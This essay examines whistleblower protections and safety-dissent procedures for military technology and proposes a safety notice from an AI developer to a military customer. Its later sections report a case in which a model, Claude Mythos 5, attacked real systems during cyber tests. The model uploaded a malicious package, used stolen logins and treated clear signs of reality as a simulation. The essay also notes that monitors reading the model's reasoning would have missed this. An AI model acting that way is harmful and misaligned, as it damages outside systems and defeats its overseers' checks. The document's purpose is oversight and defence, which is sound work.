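Under the False Claims Act, an engineer who knows that a company has defrauded the government can also sue on the government's behalf. The engineer files the lawsuit under seal, and the Justice Department then decides whether to take it over. The company may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the engineer normally receives 15 to 30 per cent of the amount recovered. A fraud that cost the government $10 million could bring the engineer between $4.5 million and $9 million. The act also prohibits retaliation.

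But the lawsuit must concern a false claim for payment, and a dangerous product alone is not enough. If a company admits that its model often fails and the Pentagon buys it anyway, there is probably no fraud. The process is also slow and starts in secret, so it is a poor way to stop a weapon that is about to be used.

Nira Schwartz's lawsuit against the defence company TRW shows what can happen when the evidence is classified. TRW hired her in 1995 to work on software meant to help a missile interceptor tell warheads from decoys in space. She came to believe that the software could not do this reliably and that TRW was misleading the government. TRW dismissed her in early 1996, and she sued under the False Claims Act that April.

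TRW denied wrongdoing. In 1998 a team of scientists advising the Pentagon found weaknesses in the software but judged it well designed, and expected it to work in a future test if the targets behaved as predicted. In March 1999, almost three years after Schwartz sued, the Justice Department declined to join the case. Postol, the physicist who had challenged Patriot's success rate, took up her cause in 2000 and accused the Pentagon and its contractors of hiding the software's failure.

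GAO examined the dispute in 2002 and did not fully vindicate either side. Boeing, the lead contractor, and TRW had disclosed in written reports the main problems with a 1997 flight test, including that the sensor often detected targets where there were none. That made it harder to argue that they had hidden everything. But the scientists had used data that the two companies had selected and processed. GAO concluded that the scientists had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim that the software picked out the mock warhead.

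Schwartz had sued on behalf of the United States, but the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if disclosure would harm national security. The judge accepted this, which excluded evidence she needed to continue, and the case ended without a trial or a ruling on the question. The security interest was real, because an enemy who knew how the software recognised decoys could design better ones. The Pentagon had also chosen a competing interceptor from Raytheon in December 1998, so its main design no longer depended on TRW's software.

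The state secrets privilege can hide an ordinary safety failure. The Supreme Court established its modern form in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 crash. The widows had asked for the accident report, and the Air Force had refused, citing secret equipment on board. When the report became public decades later, it contained no secrets about that equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might honestly have wanted to protect other details of the bomber.

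### New laws for AI, and their military exceptions

Legislators have begun to write protections specifically for people who work on AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain why with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal.

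California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

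SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the law probably does not protect an engineer who warns that a model will cause mass casualties in a lawful American military operation. The exclusion does not cover unlawful operations, but a developer's employees may know too little about an operation to judge whether it is lawful.

The European Union's AI Act has an even broader exception, for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act still covers the civilian uses of a model that has both civilian and military customers, but not a version made only for the armed forces. From 2 August 2026, under the act's original timetable, the EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the act. This protection does not extend to people who report faults in purely military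 systems, because the act does not apply to those systems.

The US Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which has no military exception, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who won their case would be reinstated with double back pay, and no confidentiality agreement could waive these rights. But the bill protects only lawful disclosures, so it would not allow anyone to share classified information with someone without clearance. Its list of recipients includes regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's own company, but not the military customer, so an engineer who went straight to a programme office would still have to rely on section 4701 for protection.

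The bill has support from both parties, and MeriTalk reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead a companion bill in the House. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have endorsed the bill. But in June 2026, the latest action listed by wtfvote.us's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025.

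### Who may be told

Civil servants and soldiers have their own legal protections. Civil servants can warn the widest range of people, because they can take unclassified information to the press unless a statute forbids it. That freedom may shrink. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a large expansion of non-disclosure agreements for federal staff. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for breaking such agreements.

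Anyone who handles secrets also risks losing their security clearance, and often their job with it. Federal law prohibits agencies from withdrawing a clearance as a reprisal, but courts rarely review such decisions.

| Person who warns | Who may be told | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a Pentagon contractor | Responsible managers, Pentagon contract officials, an inspector general, GAO, Congress, law enforcement or a court | Section 4701: complaint to an inspector general, then a lawsuit | Does not cover the press, and may not cover other transactions |
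| Contractor with a security clearance | The same people, if cleared for the information. For intelligence work, mainly the agency's head or inspector general, or the congressional intelligence committees | Section 4701, or a separate law for intelligence work that the executive branch enforces | Loss of clearance, and the state secrets privilege |
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Unclassified: almost anyone, including the press. Classified: an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and, within limits, Congress | Whistleblower Protection Act: complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, then an appeal to an employment board | Possible new non-disclosure agreements |
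| Soldier | The chain of command, an inspector general or Congress | Military Whistleblower Protection Act: complaint to an inspector general within a year, and correction of service records | No right to sue for damages |

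## Procedures that oblige an organisation to answer a warning

Legal protection may keep an engineer employed, but it does not oblige anyone to answer the warning. Four organisations that manage dangerous technology have tried to create such an obligation. The US Navy started a submarine safety programme after losing USS Thresher in 1963. NASA strengthened its engineers' right to contest decisions after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a similar process for its own staff. Britain set up a regulator for military aviation after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

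| Procedure | Who must reply | By when | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine safety programme | The crew or office that the auditors have inspected | For crews, 15 days for defects that affect certification and 60 days for others | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office |
| NASA formal dissent | Each level of management that hears the appeal | "Timely", with no number of days | The managers who hear the appeal, but not the dissenter |
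| NRC differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after a panel's review | A target of about four months | NRC managers, but not the dissenter |
| British military aviation regulation | The unit or company that the regulator has audited | A date that depends on how serious the finding is | The regulator, or the senior officer accountable for the flying |

### Submarines after Thresher

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's view in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors used ultrasound, then a new technique, to test as many joints as they could without delaying the ship. They tested 145 and found 14 per cent substandard, which suggests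 more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine (3,000 × 0.14 = 420).

At least one joint probably failed at depth and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice seems to have blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

The shipyard therefore had measured evidence of bad joints before Thresher sailed, but the submarine still went to sea and dived deep. With a random sample of 145 joints, the true number of bad ones could have been anywhere from about 250 to 600, and even 250 was cause for concern.

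Within two months the Navy had created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). It covers only the parts that keep a submarine watertight or bring it back to the surface after flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. This narrow scope makes very strict rules practical, and Navy drawings mark exactly where the rules apply. The Navy has also adapted the programme to software, because computers steer the newest submarines.

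For every part inside that boundary, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", such as a signed weld record or the result of a pressure test. Sullivan explained that the Navy cannot certify a part without such evidence, however skilled the worker or good the workmanship. The shipyard has to prove that a weld is sound, so a worker who doubts it does not have to prove that it will fail. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, by contrast, were expected to prove that it was unsafe.

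Three separate offices must agree before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule and presents the evidence. The technical authority, made up of engineers the Navy has formally put in charge of particular subjects, sets the standards and decides on any exceptions. The safety office audits the work. Any of the three can halt certification until a problem is resolved, and the official who signs must check that the offices have discussed and settled any dissent.

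### SUBSAFE's record

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented.

The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should, because many of the early losses involved much cruder submarines. The Navy lost only three submarines in the 18 years from the end of the Second World War to 1963. SUBSAFE might have saved only Thresher, since one of the others had a battery fire and the other collided with a surface ship. The later record is still impressive. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but the hull held and the submarine reached the surface.

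Success also weakened the programme. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent and had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985 and increased its audits. Annual staff training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2003, Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave the Navy with too few engineers to oversee the work.

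Auditors' findings now come with deadlines. In June 2023 a squadron judged the SUBSAFE programme aboard USS New Hampshire below standard and listed six deficiencies, two of them urgent. The crew had 15 days to report what it had done about the urgent ones and 60 days for the rest. It could not take the submarine to sea until the squadron had checked the urgent corrections. The crew met both deadlines, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy’s Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026).

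Navy headquarters also audited the office that manages attack submarines and made 15 recommendations in 2024 and 2025. By April 2026 the office had carried out 14 and had an approved extension for the last, which concerned record-keeping. The inspector general called the oversight effective, but the evaluation covered only three submarines, chosen partly because they were in port, and relied heavily on the Navy's own paperwork.

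That paperwork can be false. For 32 years Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the false results affected 30 submarines and more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. A laboratory employee discovered the altered records in 2017. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including the cost of 50,000 hours of engineering work, to find out how dangerous the parts were.

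In 2024 it emerged that some welders at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia had knowingly broken welding procedures. Workers had admitted it themselves or called a company hotline, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine. The Navy certified three ships already in service as safe while experts assessed 23 others, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. In both cases SUBSAFE's demand for evidence depended on someone at the supplier being willing to say the evidence was wrong.

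### Dissent at NASA

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia, in which seven astronauts died, recommended that NASA create something like SUBSAFE, an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), addressed to NASA staff, explains that NASA first proposed to copy the Navy's system of formally appointed engineers but later moved away from it. Engineering and safety specialists now have separate funding and a separate chain of command, but the programme manager is still ultimately responsible for the mission.

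Under NASA's governance policy (2023), an engineer who thinks a decision is wrong can file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. If the engineer is still dissatisfied, they can appeal as far as the head of the agency. Anyone who rejects the dissent must give their reasons to the engineer and to the managers above.

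The policy sets no deadline in days, and a dissent does not automatically halt the work. The procedure also starts only if somebody files a dissent. Hyde and colleagues describe a common situation in which managers have accepted a risk and strong disagreement continues, but nobody files the dissent that would force a resolution.

A formal right to an answer is also little help before managers have decided, when a warning is most likely to change their minds. In 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether the crew could safely return in it. The Space Review reported that, amid rumours of formal dissents, NASA officials said there was no decision yet to dissent from.

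NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes its finding that technical authorities felt managers undervalued or ignored their views. More data was analysed before the final decision only after "governance intervention". According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, some people felt they had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe.

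NASA sided with the doubters on the most important decision and brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts returned in another spacecraft months later. But NASA had launched them after thrusters failed on both earlier test flights, accepting the risk without resolving the cause of the failures. The failed mission cost the government about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

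The investigators blamed part of the trouble on a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft. NASA's safety panel formally recommended contracts that give the agency enough technical insight to manage its risks, SpaceQ reported. The panel also worried that departing staff and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. The armed forces face a similar problem when they buy a finished AI model whose training and tests they have not seen.

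### The nuclear regulator and the Nimrod review

Some agencies' dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, while others investigate it and reach a conclusion. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* found few public examples of these channels leading to change.

The NRC's process is the more demanding kind. A three-person panel reviews the employee's case, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. A senior manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process to challenge the agency's handling of newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive the shaking those faults might cause.

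The NRC rejected Peck's opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the plant kept running. Peck got a reasoned answer, unlike Hawley, who warned about Patriot in 1992. But the first decision took about ten months, which would have been far too long if the danger had been urgent. In a 2018 internal NRC study, some employees said that raising differing views had harmed their appraisals or careers.

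Britain's reform began with an accident that a safety review should have prevented. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe to fly. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft that had flown for so many years must be safe anyway.

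The ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes safety rules, audits units and companies, and can restrict or withdraw their approvals. Senior officers known as duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life in the flying they oversee, and must stop the flying if that risk becomes intolerable. The authority is separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft, but it is still part of the ministry.

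Requiring evidence that aircraft are safe can stop people flying even when there has been no crash. In April 2014 the RAF stopped almost all gliding by its air cadets because it could no longer show that the gliders were airworthy. Two years later the government decided not to restore much of the fleet, and many cadets lost the chance to fly. Fatal accidents have continued since the reform, including a Hawk jet crash in 2018 that killed an engineer. The RAF's aircraft have changed too much since 2006 for a simple comparison of losses before and after the reform.

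### What an AI developer's notice would contain

Suppose an AI developer discovers a dangerous behaviour in a model it has already delivered. These procedures suggest sending the military customer a short, numbered notice that contains:

- the behaviour, and the conditions in which it appears
- the test evidence, and how confident the developer is in it
- the affected versions and uses
- an interim limit on use that the customer can apply at once
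- a named recipient and a deadline for reply

The interim limit matters most in the first few days, and it was what the Patriot message of 1991 lacked.

Parts of such a notice already appear in several rules and proposals, including the Pentagon's 72-hour clause. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving the civilian systems it covers.

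The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 guidance on generative AI encourages organisations to record and share incidents, but it is voluntary. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including the affected version and how to reproduce the flaw. Neither obliges a military programme office to answer a report, or a unit to limit its use of the model while it waits for that answer.

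### A model that discounts signs of reality

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

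Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Now imagine a similar tendency in a model inside Tarpon, an invented tool that a Navy unit uses to attack a practice copy of its own network and find weak points. The model's developer is a subcontractor. The prime contractor, which holds the main contract with the Navy, built the rest of Tarpon. If someone connects the practice network to a real one by mistake, the model might carry on attacking. The developer's notice could read as follows, with test figures borrowed from Anthropic:

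| Part of the notice | Contents in outline |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model sometimes discounts evidence that its target is real and continues to attack |
| Conditions | Long cyber tasks in which the instructions describe a simulation, a real network is reachable and the task has no permitted solution |
| Test evidence | Severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs of a test that recreates these conditions |
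| Versions and uses | Version 1, in all practice attacks. Version 2 is also affected, at about 30 per cent |
| Interim limit | Use Tarpon only on a physically separate network, and have a person check the separation before each run |
| Confidence | High that the behaviour exists, low on how often it will appear in Tarpon. Cause unknown |
| Recipient | The head of the Tarpon programme office, by name, with a named deputy and a copy to the prime contractor |
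| Reply | Receipt within 24 hours, a decision on the interim limit within 72 hours and a full answer within 15 days |

The percentages come from a test designed to provoke the behaviour, so they do not predict how often accidents will happen. The developer could also test Tarpon itself, but a small test that found no problem would be weak evidence that none exists, as with Lantern's swapped labels.

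The notice should also warn the unit against relying on software that monitors the model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic found that such software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating the surroundings as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

The Navy requires a report on an urgent submarine defect within 15 days, but the submarine stays in port until the crew has fixed the defect. Tarpon would remain in use, and a 15-day deadline would have been too late for Dhahran, so the interim limit needs a much shorter one.

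The developer may have to correct its notice too. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of three of the incidents, Anthropic regarded them as closer to operational failures. A customer who relied on that account might have checked its network settings and done nothing more. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault, so customers would have needed a second notice.

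### From the developer to the unit

On Monday the developer sends the notice to the prime contractor and the programme office. Subcontracting could keep the notice from reaching the programme office. The developer may have agreed to deal with the Navy only through the prime contractor, or may not know which office bought Tarpon. The prime contractor might decide that its own safeguards solve the problem, or withhold the notice until it has a repair to offer. The main contract could prevent this by naming a government safety contact whom any subcontractor may approach directly.

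The programme office receives the notice on Monday afternoon. Because of a *missing duty to reply*, the office could file the notice and do nothing, or ask for more data and let Tarpon run while it waits. The Navy could prevent this by ordering in advance that the interim limit takes effect on Thursday unless the office has decided otherwise, so that delay would no longer leave the unit exposed. An official with authority to accept the risk could lift the limit at any time, but would have to sign for the decision and give a reason.

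On Thursday the office sends the unit a one-page order to separate the networks, check the separation before each run and report any contact between Tarpon and an outside system. The crew don't need the details of the developer's experiments. Secrecy could still keep the order from some users. If another unit has borrowed Tarpon for a secret operation, the programme office may not know that unit has a copy.

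Secrecy can also block the reply. Suppose the unit finds that Tarpon touched a real server the previous month. The developer needs to know the model version, the instructions it received, what signs it encountered that the server was real, and whether it stopped. The unit may be unable to release the log, but someone with the right clearance and enough technical knowledge could extract those facts from it. If nobody does, the developer must write its next notice without the only evidence from actual use.

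By the fifteenth day the office has to choose a longer-term answer. Installing version 2 would reduce the problem but not remove it. Keeping the networks apart would protect against an accidental connection, but would not help if the Navy later chose to give Tarpon access to a live network. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The office might therefore also require a person to approve each attack.

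### Objections

Developers constantly find faults in general-purpose models, and a programme office that had to answer a report of every one would soon stop reading the reports carefully. A developer can do much of the sorting first. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found only the same four incidents at that level of severity. The four involved related behaviour in similar tests, so one notice with updates could have covered them all. The Navy's separate deadlines for urgent and ordinary defects also help. Sorting can still hide a serious case, as when Anthropic's first, narrower search missed one of the four.

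A notice could also help an enemy, who might try to make a model treat a real target as simulated. The programme office can reduce this risk by sending every user the interim limit but restricting the test details and the list of affected units. Keeping the behaviour itself secret achieves less if it is already public, as with Mythos 5, whose transcript Anthropic published. If nobody else has found the flaw, there is a good case for telling very few people why the limit exists until a repair is ready.

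Commercial self-interest can distort a notice. A developer may keep quiet for fear of losing the contract, or send long, vague warnings to protect itself in court. In the Tarpon example, the notice also advertises the newer version, since 30 per cent looks much better than 80. Independent tests would help with all of these problems. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. The steel fraud in Tacoma is a good reason for a military customer to rerun some of the developer's tests itself.

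The hardest objection to an automatic limit concerns civilian control of the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations, and an automatic limit would let a company interrupt the use of a military tool, at least briefly, by giving notice. But the limit would be binding only because the government had chosen to make it so. Officials could decide which uses it covered, exempt units in combat or let a commander suspend it during an attack. SUBSAFE divides authority in a similar way. A shipyard that finds a bad weld has to report it, but Navy officials decide whether the submarine sails. An exemption for combat would leave some units with only a warning, perhaps when a mistake would do most harm. But an official would have had to sign the exemption, so ministers or Congress could ask that person why.
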